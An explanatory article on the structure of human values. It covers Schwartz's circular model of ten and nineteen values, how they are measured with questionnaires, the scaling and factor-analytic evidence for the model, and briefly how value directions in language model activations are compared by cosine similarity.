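# How human values are organised: circular, factor and hierarchical models, and tests inside language models

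## What a value is, how values are measured, and what "structure" means

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security, achievement or the welfare of others, that a person treats as a guiding principle in life. Psychologists have listed such goals since 1931, when Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport proposed six value orientations. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, traces this work from them to Milton Rokeach, who in 1973 listed 36 values that he thought all people share, and to Shalom Schwartz, whose 1992 theory now dominates the field.

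Schwartz also proposed that values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Other accounts describe values using a small number of underlying dimensions, or as groups nested inside larger groups. In 2025 and 2026, researchers examined whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, internally represent values in any of these arrangements.

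### Values, attitudes, traits and norms

The usual definition of values comes from Schwartz, who describes them as "transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" (restated in Schwartz and Cieciuch's *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, 2021). "Transsituational" means that the goal applies across settings, so someone who values honesty values it at work, in sport and among friends. Values also guide action through trade-offs, because most actions serve some values and conflict with others. Schwartz's example, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), is going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

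An attitude is narrower than a value. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, define attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito in the bedroom to capitalism. Attitudes can be negative, while values are mostly positive and matter more to how people see themselves. Inferring a value from an attitude is risky. A survey respondent who picks free speech as the country's most important aim may be tolerant, but Schwartz points out that an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government could give the same answer.

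A trait describes how a person tends to behave, while a value describes what the person thinks is worth pursuing, so a timid person can still value daring. Traits and values are related, though. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which people who scored higher on the trait of agreeableness gave somewhat less importance to power.

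Norms belong to groups. *Values* (2015) describes them as guidelines for doing the right or moral thing. A person can follow a norm, such as queueing, without caring much about any goal behind it.

### Importance and structure

Two invented people, Anna and Ben, rate four values on a scale from 1 to 6. Anna gives achievement 6, power 5, benevolence 3 and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) 2. Ben gives achievement 3, power 2, benevolence 6 and universalism 5. Anna ranks achievement and power above the other two values, while Ben ranks them below.

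Suppose Anna and Ben are each offered a promotion that would leave no time to look after a sick friend. For both, the new job would serve achievement and power but conflict with benevolence. Anna accepts and Ben declines, though they face the same conflict. The *importance* of a value is how highly a person ranks it, and the *value structure* is the pattern of which values are compatible and which conflict. Schwartz claims in *Basic Human Values* that people may differ a great deal in how important each value is to them, but that the same conflicts and compatibilities organise everyone's values.

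Researchers cannot observe such conflicts directly in a survey, so they infer them from how people rate different values. If pursuing achievement helps most people pursue power but hinders them in pursuing benevolence, then people who rate achievement highly should tend to rate power highly and benevolence lower. Anna and Ben fit this pattern. However, a pattern across many people does not prove that any one of them feels the conflict, and it could appear in a sample for other reasons, for instance because some occupations attract people with a particular set of values.

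### The ten values and the two questionnaires

Schwartz derived his values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. The original theory has ten values, listed below in their order around the circle, with examples from the items that measure them.

| Value | Central goal | Example items |
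|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | creativity, freedom |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | ambition, capability |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wealth, authority |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | social order |
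| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break rules | politeness, obedience |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | devoutness, humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | helpfulness, loyalty |
| Universalism | Tolerance and care for all people and for nature | equality, social justice |

A refined version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

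The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) is the older of the two main questionnaires. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, describes it as 57 abstract terms, each with a short explanation. One item is social justice, explained as correcting injustice and caring for the weak. Respondents first pick their most and least important values from a list. They then rate the rest against these, from -1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance).

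This is hard for people who have never put their values into words, and the survey worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling. Schwartz therefore developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which never mentions values. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two. For example, an item for self-direction describes someone who likes to come up with new ideas and do things in an original way. Respondents rate how much like them this person is, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". They are asked to compare the person with themselves because comparing themselves with the person might make them think of facts about themselves that the portrait leaves out.

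The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) has several versions. The European Social Survey, a large repeated survey of national populations, uses one with 21 items. Another has 40, and the revised version for the 19 values, the PVQ-RR, has 57. A respondent's score for a value is the mean of their answers to the items for that value. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the European Social Survey version as using 1 for "very much like me", whereas Schwartz and Cieciuch use 6 for the same answer.

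The scores contain a fair amount of noise. Schwartz reports the average internal consistency of the ten values, which measures how well the items for one value agree (1 is perfect). It is .57 for the 21-item PVQ, .61 for the SVS, .64 for the 40-item PVQ and .77 for the PVQ-RR. These figures fall short of 1 partly because the items for each value are designed to cover different aspects of it. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so a short questionnaire can hide a structure that a longer one would show.

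### From ratings to a table of correlations

A correlation between scores on two values is a number from -1 to 1. It is positive when people who score high on one value tend to score high on the other, negative when they tend to score low on the other, and near zero when the two scores are unrelated. Ten values form 45 pairs, so there are 45 correlations. The value structure that researchers obtain from a questionnaire describes the pattern in those correlations.

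Before computing them, most researchers correct for the way each person uses the scale. Suppose Carla rates achievement 5, power 4, benevolence 2 and universalism 1. Her mean is 3 and Anna's is 4. If we subtract each woman's mean from her own ratings, which is called *centring*, both end up with +2, +1, -1 and -2. They have the same priorities, but Anna rates each value one point higher. Ben's centred ratings are -1, -2, +2 and +1. In practice, researchers subtract the person's mean over all the items or remove the influence of that mean statistically.

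The correction matters a lot for values because people tend to rate most of them as important. Among 327 British psychology students, Borg and Bardi found that every pair of the ten values correlated positively in the raw ratings. In the other four samples they compared, at least 76% of the pairs did. Taken at face value, the students' ratings show no conflict between values, only that some students give higher ratings than others.

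Schwartz argues that trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so researchers should measure the relative importance of values. Borg and Bardi do not dispute that relative scores are often appropriate, but they object to treating a person's mean rating as mere response style. Someone who rates every value highly may really be more guided by values than someone who rates none of them highly, and centring, which subtracts each person's mean from their ratings, removes this information. For the study of structure, the case for centring seems stronger, since a conflict between values is a matter of relative priority. However, the subtraction itself lowers the correlations between values.

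The table below shows the result for a group of Israeli students who answered both questionnaires. Schwartz reports their results in full for all ten values, after correcting for each student's mean. Rows are PVQ scores and columns are SVS scores.

| PVQ score | Power (SVS) | Achievement (SVS) | Benevolence (SVS) | Universalism (SVS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | .60 | .39 | -.18 | -.43 |
| Achievement | .42 | .53 | -.16 | -.33 |
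| Benevolence | -.40 | -.24 | .55 | .20 |
| Universalism | -.26 | -.23 | -.08 | .55 |

The diagonal shows how well the two questionnaires agree on the same value. With a single questionnaire, it would contain only 1s, and the two halves of the table would mirror each other. Power and achievement correlate positively, at .39 and .42, and both correlate negatively with benevolence and universalism, between -.16 and -.43. These real data show the same pattern as Anna and Ben, though it is weaker and less tidy. Benevolence and universalism, which the theory places side by side, correlate at .20 in one half of the table and -.08 in the other, so they are barely related in this sample.

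### Circle, factors, nested groups

Circular models arrange values in a ring, with more similar values closer together. One action can often serve neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, but usually cannot serve values on opposite sides. Schwartz expects this because pursuing one value has consequences that help or hinder the pursuit of others. Schwartz and Cieciuch compare the ring to the colour circle, where one hue shades into the next. The theory specifies the order of the values but not the spacing between them, and the boundaries between values are largely a matter of convenience.

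A factor model explains every correlation between values by a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors. Two values go together when they depend on the same factor in the same direction, and conflict when they depend on it in opposite directions. A value's loading on a factor is how strongly it depends on that factor. The model does not require the values to form a ring. They might cluster at the ends of the dimensions with empty space between, or need a third or fourth dimension.

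A nested grouping, or tree, sorts values into groups and those groups into larger ones. Two values in the same small group resemble each other more than either resembles a value outside it. Each value must belong to a single branch, which makes hedonism hard to place because in Schwartz's theory it shares something with both openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) and self-enhancement (power and achievement). A tree also doesn't specify which groups are next to each other, which is the central claim of a circular model.

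### Activations, directions and cosine similarity

A language model splits text into short pieces and processes them through a series of layers, often dozens. At every layer, it represents each piece by a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called an *activation*. One can think of an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

A *direction* in that space is an arrow, also written as a list of numbers. Researchers look for a direction along which texts that express a value, such as security, lie further out than texts that do not. They usually do this by contrasting the two kinds of text. The result is a *value vector* for security. They can then measure how similar the vectors for different values are.

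The usual measure is *cosine similarity*. Multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two arrows' lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here is an invented example with two dimensions instead of thousands. Let security be (4, 3), conformity (3, 4), benevolence (-3, 4) and stimulation (-4, -3). Each arrow has length 5.

- For security and conformity the sum is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and 24/25 = 0.96. The arrows point almost the same way.
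- For security and benevolence the sum is 4×(-3) + 3×4 = 0. The arrows stand at a right angle.
- For security and stimulation the sum is 4×(-4) + 3×(-3) = -25, and -25/25 = -1. The arrows point in opposite directions.

Length plays no part. If security were (8, 6), all three results would stay the same.

Cosine similarity is closely related to correlation. If we list everyone's scores for each of two values and subtract each list's average from its scores, the cosine between the two lists equals their correlation. Researchers can therefore analyse a table of cosines from a model in the same ways as a table of correlations from a survey.

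However, the table of correlations comes from many people saying what matters to them, while the table of cosines comes from one model's representations of texts about values, without anyone ranking the values. Security and conformity may be close together in a model because they have similar priority in its behaviour, or only because people write about them in similar words.

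## The circular model: ten values ordered by conflict and compatibility

Before Schwartz, most researchers who sorted values into types treated the types as independent, so a person's score on one would not predict their scores on the others. Rokeach had suspected that some values oppose each other, for example personal values and social ones. Schwartz put such oppositions at the centre of the theory he first set out in 1992 and presented again in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994). The theory starts from what happens when people act on their values.

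### From consequences to a circle

Pursuing one value can affect the pursuit of others through its psychological, practical or social consequences. Someone who keeps to inherited religious customs will find it harder to seek novelty and adventure, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Someone who works for personal success tends to gain authority, which makes further success easier, so achievement and power support each other. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both lead people to behave in ways their close group approves of.

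Going through the pairs in this way gives a list of conflicts and compatibilities, which by itself could fit many arrangements. Schwartz gets a circle from it by claiming that each value shares a motivation with the values on either side. He names the shared motivation for every pair of neighbours:

| Neighbours | What both involve |
|---|---|
| Self-direction and stimulation | Interest in novelty and mastery for their own sake |
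| Stimulation and hedonism | Desire for pleasant arousal |
| Hedonism and achievement | Self-centred satisfaction |
| Achievement and power | Social superiority and esteem |
| Power and security | Controlling relationships and resources to ward off uncertainty |
| Security and conformity | Protecting order and harmony in relations |
| Security and tradition | Preserving social arrangements that give certainty |
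| Conformity and tradition | Subordinating oneself to what society expects |
| Conformity and benevolence | Behaviour that promotes close relationships |
| Tradition and benevolence | Devotion to one's own group |
| Benevolence and universalism | Concern for others beyond selfish interests |
| Universalism and self-direction | Reliance on one's own judgement and comfort with diversity |

The link between power and security closes the ring. Without it, the shared motivations would arrange the values in a line, with power and security at opposite ends as the least similar pair. Both values involve keeping threats under control, power through wealth and authority and security through social order, though this is one of the less obvious links.

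The farther apart two values are on the circle, the less motivation they share and the more they conflict. Self-direction has much in common with stimulation and less with hedonism, and it conflicts with security, conformity and tradition on the far side. Schwartz summarises the conflicts in two contrasts. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence).

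Researchers can also use the order to predict how the values correlate with other variables. Suppose that voting for left-wing parties correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security, an example from Schwartz's overview of the theory. The correlations should then decline step by step from universalism to security in both directions around the circle, through benevolence, tradition and conformity on one side and through self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power on the other. If one value breaks the sequence, researchers have reason to look for a special circumstance that ties it to the vote.

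### Tradition and hedonism

The table has twelve pairs of neighbours, two more than a ring of ten values would have, because tradition has no wedge of its own. Schwartz places it in the same wedge as conformity but further from the centre, so both values border on security and benevolence. They share a wedge because they share the goal of subordinating oneself to others' expectations. Conformity means giving way to people one deals with often, such as parents, teachers or bosses, whose expectations may change, whereas tradition means giving way to fixed religious and cultural customs from the past. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, suggest that tradition lies further out because it is more abstract and more strongly opposed to openness.

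An earlier version of the theory put tradition elsewhere. Schwartz moved it outside conformity when the averaged results of his first 36 samples showed it there. Because he revised the theory to fit those samples, only later ones can test this part of it.

Hedonism sits on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement, but in about two thirds of samples it lies closer to openness. Schwartz and colleagues attribute this to differences in anxiety, since people seek pleasure and novelty when they feel fairly safe but often seek power to protect themselves from a threat.

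### Nineteen values on the same circle

If values form a continuum, as colours do, the ten names only label parts of it. The border between security and conformity is then a convention, but the order of the values can be tested. Evidence could show, for example, that security does not lie far from stimulation. Schwartz and colleagues recall that the 1992 statement of the theory called its division of the circle "arbitrary" and allowed for a later division that would predict more.

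The researchers proposed this division because some of the ten values seemed to combine goals that relate differently to other traits and attitudes. Self-direction, for instance, correlates strongly with the personality trait of openness. When the researchers separated items about independent thought from items about independent action, thought alone accounted for the correlation. Security also seemed to combine different goals. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the stability of society tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, while caring about one's own safety did not predict this view.

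To find further splits, the researchers went through the definition of each value looking for distinct components. They then checked each candidate against maps from 344 earlier samples in 83 countries and against four studies that had used confirmatory factor analysis, a test of how well groupings fixed in advance reproduce the correlations. The result was 19 values:

| Original value | Values in the refined theory |
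|---|---|
| Self-direction | Self-direction of thought; self-direction of action |
| Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Achievement, now only success in the eyes of others |
| Power | Dominance over people; control of resources |
| *New, between power and security* | Face: keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation |
| Security | Personal security; societal security |
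| Tradition | Tradition |
| Conformity | Following rules; not upsetting other people |
| *New, between conservation and self-transcendence* | Humility: recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things |
| Benevolence | Being dependable; caring for people close to oneself |
| Universalism | Concern for justice and equality; protecting nature; tolerance |

The new values are partly based on items from the older questionnaires, which had counted items about public image as measures of power, and items about being humble or accepting one's lot as measures of tradition.

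Since the borders are conventions, the case for 19 values depends on how useful they are. Schwartz and colleagues asked people whether it is hard to get ahead without lots of money. The relevant original values explained 14.3% of the variation in answers, and their narrower successors explained 16.5%. The gain is modest, but the finer division also showed which part of each value mattered. Valuing control of resources predicted agreement, while valuing dominance over people did not improve the prediction.

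The refined theory also divides the circle in half in two further ways. One division separates values with a *personal focus*, which concern outcomes for oneself, from values with a *social focus*, which concern outcomes for others or for institutions. Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, face and personal security have a personal focus. Societal security, tradition, conformity, humility, benevolence and universalism have a social focus, so this division splits the original security value in two.

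The other division separates *growth* from *self-protection*. The growth values are universalism, benevolence, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, which motivate people more when they are free of anxiety. Power, face, security, tradition and conformity protect people against anxiety and threat. Achievement lies on the border because someone may seek success to win admiration and power or to confirm their abilities. Humility is also on the border because it can express concern for others or mere compliance.

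These cuts are compatible with the contrasts between openness and conservation and between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Schwartz and Cieciuch describe the two sets as different coordinate systems for the same circle. Rotating the north–south and east–west lines on a town map by 45 degrees would likewise leave every house in the same place.

### How multidimensional scaling makes a map

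Researchers test the theory by checking whether people's answers follow the predicted order. Schwartz's early studies used a 56-item version of the Schwartz Value Survey, which gives 1,540 correlations between pairs of items, too many to judge from a table. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns these correlations into a map on which each item is a point and highly correlated items lie close together. Schwartz used a variant called Smallest Space Analysis.

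An invented example with four values shows the procedure. Self-direction, power, security and benevolence follow each other around the circle in that order. Suppose that every pair of neighbours correlates at -.2 and that the two opposite pairs (self-direction with security, and power with benevolence) correlate at -.6.

1. The program starts with some arrangement, say all four points in a row, one unit apart.
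2. It compares distances with correlations. In the row, self-direction is three units from benevolence but only two from security. This is the wrong way round, since self-direction has the higher correlation with benevolence.
3. It shifts the points a little to reduce such mismatches, and repeats this until no small shift helps.

Placing the points at the corners of a square solves the problem. If the sides are 1 unit long, neighbours are 1 unit apart and opposites about 1.41 units, so the pairs with higher correlations are closer together. Value researchers mostly use an ordinal form of scaling, in which the distances only have to match the ranking of the correlations, not their exact sizes.

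The measure of the remaining mismatch is called *stress*:

stress = √( Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² )

Here d is the distance between two points on the map, and d̂ is the nearest distance consistent with the ranking of the correlations. The sums run over all pairs of points. A stress of 0 means the map reproduces the ranking perfectly. Stress tends to rise with the number of points, because a flat map is less able to match the ranking for many pairs at once.

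The computer only plots the items as points. The analyst then draws a boundary around the items that belong to each value, extends the boundaries into wedges that meet at a common centre, and compares the order of the wedges with the theory. The map may come out rotated or mirrored, since neither changes the distances between points.

Closeness on such a map does not necessarily show that two values are compatible. Schwartz uses an item's position as a guide to its meaning, and his example of two close items is "an exciting life" and "a varied life". People might rate those two alike because the phrases mean nearly the same thing, even if they have never found that one goal helps with the other. The distances between opposite values seem more informative about conflict, since being "helpful" does not by definition rule out being "ambitious".

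### The early studies: 20 countries, then 44

*Universals in the content and structure of values* (Schwartz, 1992) presented the first large body of evidence, from 20 countries. Schwartz averaged the results of 36 samples, giving each the same weight. On the averaged map, each of the ten values had its own region, and once he had moved tradition behind conformity, the regions followed the theory exactly. Averaging removes both chance variation and whatever is peculiar to a culture, so Schwartz treats this map as a prototype to compare individual samples with.

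In 1994, Schwartz mapped the ten values separately for each of 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents in total. Most samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students. All ten values formed separate regions in only 29% of the samples. In another 39%, eight values did so and the other two were mixed together. Schwartz also counted a value as present if it shared a region with a predicted neighbour, and by this standard all ten values appeared in 84% of the samples.

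The softer standard follows from the idea that values form a continuum, on which neighbours may blur together. It nearly triples the success rate, so the results are much less impressive to a reader who doubts the continuum. Conformity and benevolence formed separate regions least often, in 60% and 63% of samples, while achievement did so in 94%.

Schwartz compared the observed order of the regions with the theoretical one by counting how many swaps of neighbouring regions, or "moves", would make them match. If hedonism and stimulation had changed places, for example, one move would correct the order. Ten samples matched perfectly, and the median was 1.7 moves. All but one of the samples needed fewer than 7 moves, which was his threshold for doing better than chance. The two broad contrasts were the most consistent, with openness opposing conservation in 96 of the 97 samples and self-enhancement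 opposing self-transcendence in 94.

Chance cannot explain ten perfect matches, because ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 different orders, not counting mirror images. But a random order is a weak comparison, because almost any account of values would place tradition near conformity and far from stimulation. The order found among the study's Mexican teachers needed 6.5 moves to match the predicted one, and it still fit better than chance. The match was also somewhat worse in samples from the Far East and South America than in Western ones. Schwartz concluded that the exact order of the ten values is not universal, but that the circle is a reasonable approximation in the vast majority of samples.

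Some individual items also fell outside the region of the value they were meant to express. *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* (Schwartz and Sagiv, 1995) examined 88 samples from 40 countries and found that this was true of about 16% of the items in the average sample.

### The refined theory in 15 samples

Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values in 2012 with a new questionnaire of 57 items, three for each value. They gave it to 6,059 people in 15 convenience samples from ten countries, including Finland, Israel, Turkey and the United States. About two thirds of the participants were university students. Nine items performed badly in a factor analysis of the combined data, so the researchers dropped them before making the maps.

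The map for the nine countries that used a six-point answer scale had a stress of .19 for its 48 items. It divided into 18 regions, with humility and not upsetting others sharing one. In 80% of the separate samples, at least 17 of the 19 values each had their own region. The researchers had the program start from the theorised circle, which might have helped the theory because scaling programs can settle on a map close to their starting point. However, they report very similar results with a starting arrangement calculated from the data.

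The theory puts universalism next to self-direction, and benevolence between universalism and the conservation values. In all 15 samples, universalism and benevolence had swapped places, although in three of them the tolerance part of universalism was next to self-direction. Schwartz and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation, but they suggest that protecting nature has become a social norm, which would draw universalism towards conformity, and that the new benevolence items describe a more voluntary kind of care for others.

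The reversal seems to depend on the questionnaire. It had not appeared in studies with the Schwartz Value Survey before 2000, but it had appeared at least partly in 58% of 112 samples that answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Both values belong to self-transcendence, so reversing them leaves the broad contrasts intact. The finer order, which distinguishes a circle of ten or 19 values from a pair of contrasts, is less certain.

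### The refined theory in 49 groups

The largest test, by Schwartz and Cieciuch, covered 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups from all inhabited continents. Researchers in each country collected the data for their own projects between 2017 and 2020, using the final version of the questionnaire in 32 languages. On the map that pooled all groups with equal weight, the 19 values appeared in exactly the theorised order.

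That order had been revised from the one proposed in 2012 to fit the 2012 samples. It places benevolence next to self-direction and universalism next to humility. The result is still good evidence for the revised order, because the data were new and could have contradicted it. But it does not support the original prediction about benevolence and universalism.

Schwartz and Cieciuch then rotated each group's map to line up with the pooled one and measured how well the coordinates agreed on each of the two dimensions. Their measure, Tucker's phi, has the same formula as cosine similarity, and they took values above .90 as agreement. All 49 groups passed on the first dimension and 40 passed on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below .85 on the second, which counts as clear disagreement.

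The questionnaire measured some values better than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch set a minimum of .60 for internal consistency. Fifteen of the 19 values exceeded it in at least 41 groups. The other four did worse:

| Value | Groups above .60 (of 49) | Mean consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction of thought | 35 | .65 |
| Achievement | 27 | .60 |
| Personal security | 16 | .58 |
| Humility | 4 | .47 |

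Humility correlated about equally with conservation and self-transcendence, which may make it hard to measure. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that no set of closely similar items can capture both sides, and they suggest accepting the low figure. Humility's position on the pooled map is therefore less certain than a single point suggests.

In more than half of the groups, a model that separated achievement, power through dominance and power through control of resources failed at least one standard for good fit. The fit tended to be worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people who live with scarcity have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest. In a later study of 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the same questionnaire consistently measured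 all 19 values.

### Regions drawn by eye

Much of this evidence depends on a person drawing lines on a map by eye. Schwartz and colleagues allow the lines to bend, as long as no region includes items of a different value. With about 50 points and flexible boundaries, a researcher who knows the theory may see wedges where someone else would see scattered points.

Defenders of the method reply that the analyst can decide on the regions before seeing the map. Bilsky and Janik, in *The structural organization of human values*, describe scaling as a procedure that starts from hypotheses about regions. Bilsky and Schwartz had already worked this way in *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values*, the forerunner of the theory. They defined eight types of value in advance, then looked for them in ratings by 455 Israelis and 331 Germans.

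The later studies added explicit rules. In the 97 samples, a region counted for a value only if Schwartz had assigned at least 70% of the items in it to that value beforehand. At least two judges also searched each map for groupings that the theory did not predict. Schwartz also tested an eleventh value, spirituality, but left it out of the theory because its items formed a region in only 42% of the samples, even after he relaxed the criterion.

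Rules of this kind determine which items belong together, but the analyst still chooses where to draw the boundaries, and judgements by eye can shift over the years. In 1994 Schwartz reported that the maps had no substantial empty areas, and took this as a sign that no major kind of value was missing. In 2012 he and his colleagues justified adding face as a value partly by pointing to a gap between power and security that had often appeared on earlier maps.

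The study of 49 groups avoids the problem of boundaries because it maps each value as a single point and measures agreement between maps numerically. But any set of points scattered around a centre can be read in some circular order, whether or not the values form a circle. Some researchers have therefore used methods that can reject a proposed structure. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Schwartz’s Theory of Human Values*, noted that support for the theory had come from Smallest Space Analysis and retested it with confirmatory factor analysis. Others have since applied formal tests of fit to the circle itself.

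## Factor models: values as a small set of dimensions

A scaling map shows which values lie close together but doesn't explain why. Factor analysis attributes the closeness to a few underlying factors, so researchers can calculate the correlations those factors imply and compare them with the observed ones.

### The model and a worked example

With all scores standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the model is

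x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of a person's answers, f is the person's positions on the factors, and e is the part of each answer that the factors leave unexplained, such as a reaction to the wording of one item. Λ is a table of loadings, with a row for each item and a column for each factor. The model assumes that the unexplained parts are unrelated to the factors and to one another. The items should then correlate as

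Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ

where Φ holds the correlations between the factors, Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged, and Θ holds the variances of the unexplained parts.

If each item depends on a single factor, the correlation between two items on the same factor is the product of their loadings. For items on different factors, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors.

Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz’ Human Values Scale?*, fitted a factor model to answers from 397 German students. Two items measured power: being in charge (loading .87) and making the decisions (.76). Two others measured achievement: showing one's abilities (.81) and being very successful (.73). The two factors correlated at .56.

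| Pair of items | Calculation | Implied | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge, decisions | .87 × .76 | .66 | .66 |
| Abilities, success | .81 × .73 | .59 | .59 |
| In charge, abilities | .87 × .56 × .81 | .39 | .41 |
| In charge, success | .87 × .56 × .73 | .36 | .34 |
| Decisions, abilities | .76 × .56 × .81 | .34 | .32 |
| Decisions, success | .76 × .56 × .73 | .31 | .35 |

Five fitted numbers (four loadings and one factor correlation) reproduce six correlations fairly well. This is a weak test because there is only one more correlation than fitted numbers, but models with dozens of items have hundreds more and can fit the data badly.

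### Exploratory and confirmatory versions

In exploratory factor analysis, every item may load on every factor, and researchers look afterwards at which items go together. The solution is not unique, because researchers can rotate the axes, which changes the loadings but not the correlations the model implies between items. Two teams can therefore report different dimensions from the same correlations. Researchers usually choose the rotation that makes most loadings either large or close to zero, because it is the easiest to interpret.

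In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), researchers decide in advance which loadings are zero. Knoppen and Saris fixed four of the eight possible loadings in the example at zero, so that, for instance, being in charge could not depend directly on achievement. With these restrictions, the factors can no longer be rotated freely, and the model can be tested against the data.

The example is a correlated-factor model, which leaves the .56 correlation between power and achievement unexplained. A second-order model explains it with a broader factor, such as self-enhancement. If power loads on self-enhancement at .8 and achievement at .7, the two should correlate at .8 × .7 = .56. Many other pairs of loadings would give the same result, so researchers need at least four narrower factors to test such a model on its own. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) added a third level in *A Hierarchical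 Structure of Basic Human Values*.

In a bifactor model, each item depends directly on a general factor and on one narrower factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated. An item about being in charge, for example, would reflect something common to all the items plus something specific to power. In a second-order model, the general factor affects the items only through the narrower ones.

### Choosing the number of factors

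Researchers doing exploratory factor analysis often start from *eigenvalues*. The first eigenvalue is the amount of variation captured by the best weighted combination of the items. Each later one is the amount captured by the best combination unrelated to the earlier ones. For the four German items, the eigenvalues are 2.34, 0.92, 0.43 and 0.31, which add up to 4, the number of items.

These four items need more than one factor, but a popular rule would keep only one. The rule drops any factor with an eigenvalue below 1, because such a factor captures less variance than a single item. If one factor explained all the correlations, we could split the items into two pairs, multiply the two pairs' correlations, and get the same product whichever way we split them. Pairing the two power items and the two achievement items gives .39, but pairing being in charge with abilities, and decisions with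 success, gives .15.

Other analysts plot the eigenvalues and look for the point where they level off, or keep only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data with the same number of people and items. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers compare the fit of models with different numbers of factors. A model with more factors usually fits better, so they must also judge whether the improvement justifies the added complexity. These methods can disagree, which partly explains why studies of values report anywhere from two to 19 dimensions.

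### When some people rate everything as important

People who rate every value highly create a separate dimension. Suppose two values correlate at -.3 when everyone uses the scale in the same way, and each score has a variance of 1. Now suppose each person adds the same amount to both ratings, and this amount is unrelated to their priorities and has a variance of .5 across people. The covariance becomes -.3 + .5 = .2, and each variance becomes 1.5. The correlation is now .2/1.5, or about .13, so two conflicting values appear mildly compatible.

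The constant affects every pair of values in the same way, so an exploratory analysis of such ratings will tend to produce a first factor on which all values load positively. This general factor describes how high people's ratings are overall, but not which values they put first.

Centring removes it, but also makes a person's ten scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value has to come with lower scores elsewhere. If all the scores have the same variance, the average correlation among k centred values must be -1/(k - 1), which is -.11 for ten values. Some of the negative correlations between centred values therefore result from the centring itself. Alternatively, researchers can keep the raw ratings and add a general factor with equal loadings on all items. This separates the overall level from the priorities without discarding it, which partly answers Borg and Bardi's objection that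 the level may be meaningful.

### Are the ten values separate factors?

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, applied confirmatory factor analysis to the 21 value items of the European Social Survey, answered by 39,596 people in 20 countries. They could not separate three pairs of neighbouring values. Knoppen and Saris list factor correlations of .97 for conformity and tradition, .95 for universalism and benevolence, and .94 for power and achievement. In ten countries, the estimate for conformity and tradition was above 1, and the highest was 1.59.

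A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so an estimate above 1 means something is wrong with the model or its items. The British data show how such estimates arise. The survey has two items for power, one about being rich and one about getting respect and having people do what one says. They correlate at only .305 with each other, but at .41 to .44 with the two achievement items, which correlate at .587 with each other. Loadings of about √.305 = .55 for power and √.587 = .77 for achievement would reproduce the correlations within each pair. The factors would then have to correlate at .42/(.55 × .77), or about .99, to reproduce the average correlation of .42 between the pairs.

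Davidov and his colleagues merged each of the three pairs, which left seven values. The merger fits the theory, which treats the borders between neighbouring values as drawn for convenience. But Knoppen and Saris asked what a combination of power and achievement would mean, and suspected that the problem lay in the items. Schwartz had chosen items to cover the breadth of each value, so items for the same value could have little in common. Being rich, for instance, may be a source of power or a sign of success.

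They tested this on two samples of German students, 397 and 321 people, who had answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. When they let the item on wealth depend on both factors, it loaded at .51 and .52 on achievement in the two samples and at only .05 and .12 on power. They then compared three selections of items for each pair of values:

| Factor correlation (sample 1 / sample 2) | European Social Survey items | All items, after correcting misplaced ones | Items chosen for similar meaning |
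|---|---|---|---|
| Power and achievement | .89 / .84 | .58 / .52 | .56 / .52 |
| Conformity and tradition | 1.0 / 1.0 | .70 / .72 | .53 / .52 |
| Universalism and benevolence | .71 / .68 | .59 / .60 | .60 / .56 |

The same students appeared to have one value or two depending on which items they answered, which is strong evidence that the survey's items exaggerate the overlap. The items explain the overlap between universalism and benevolence less fully, because they gave a correlation of only about .7 among these students, compared with .95 in the 20 countries.

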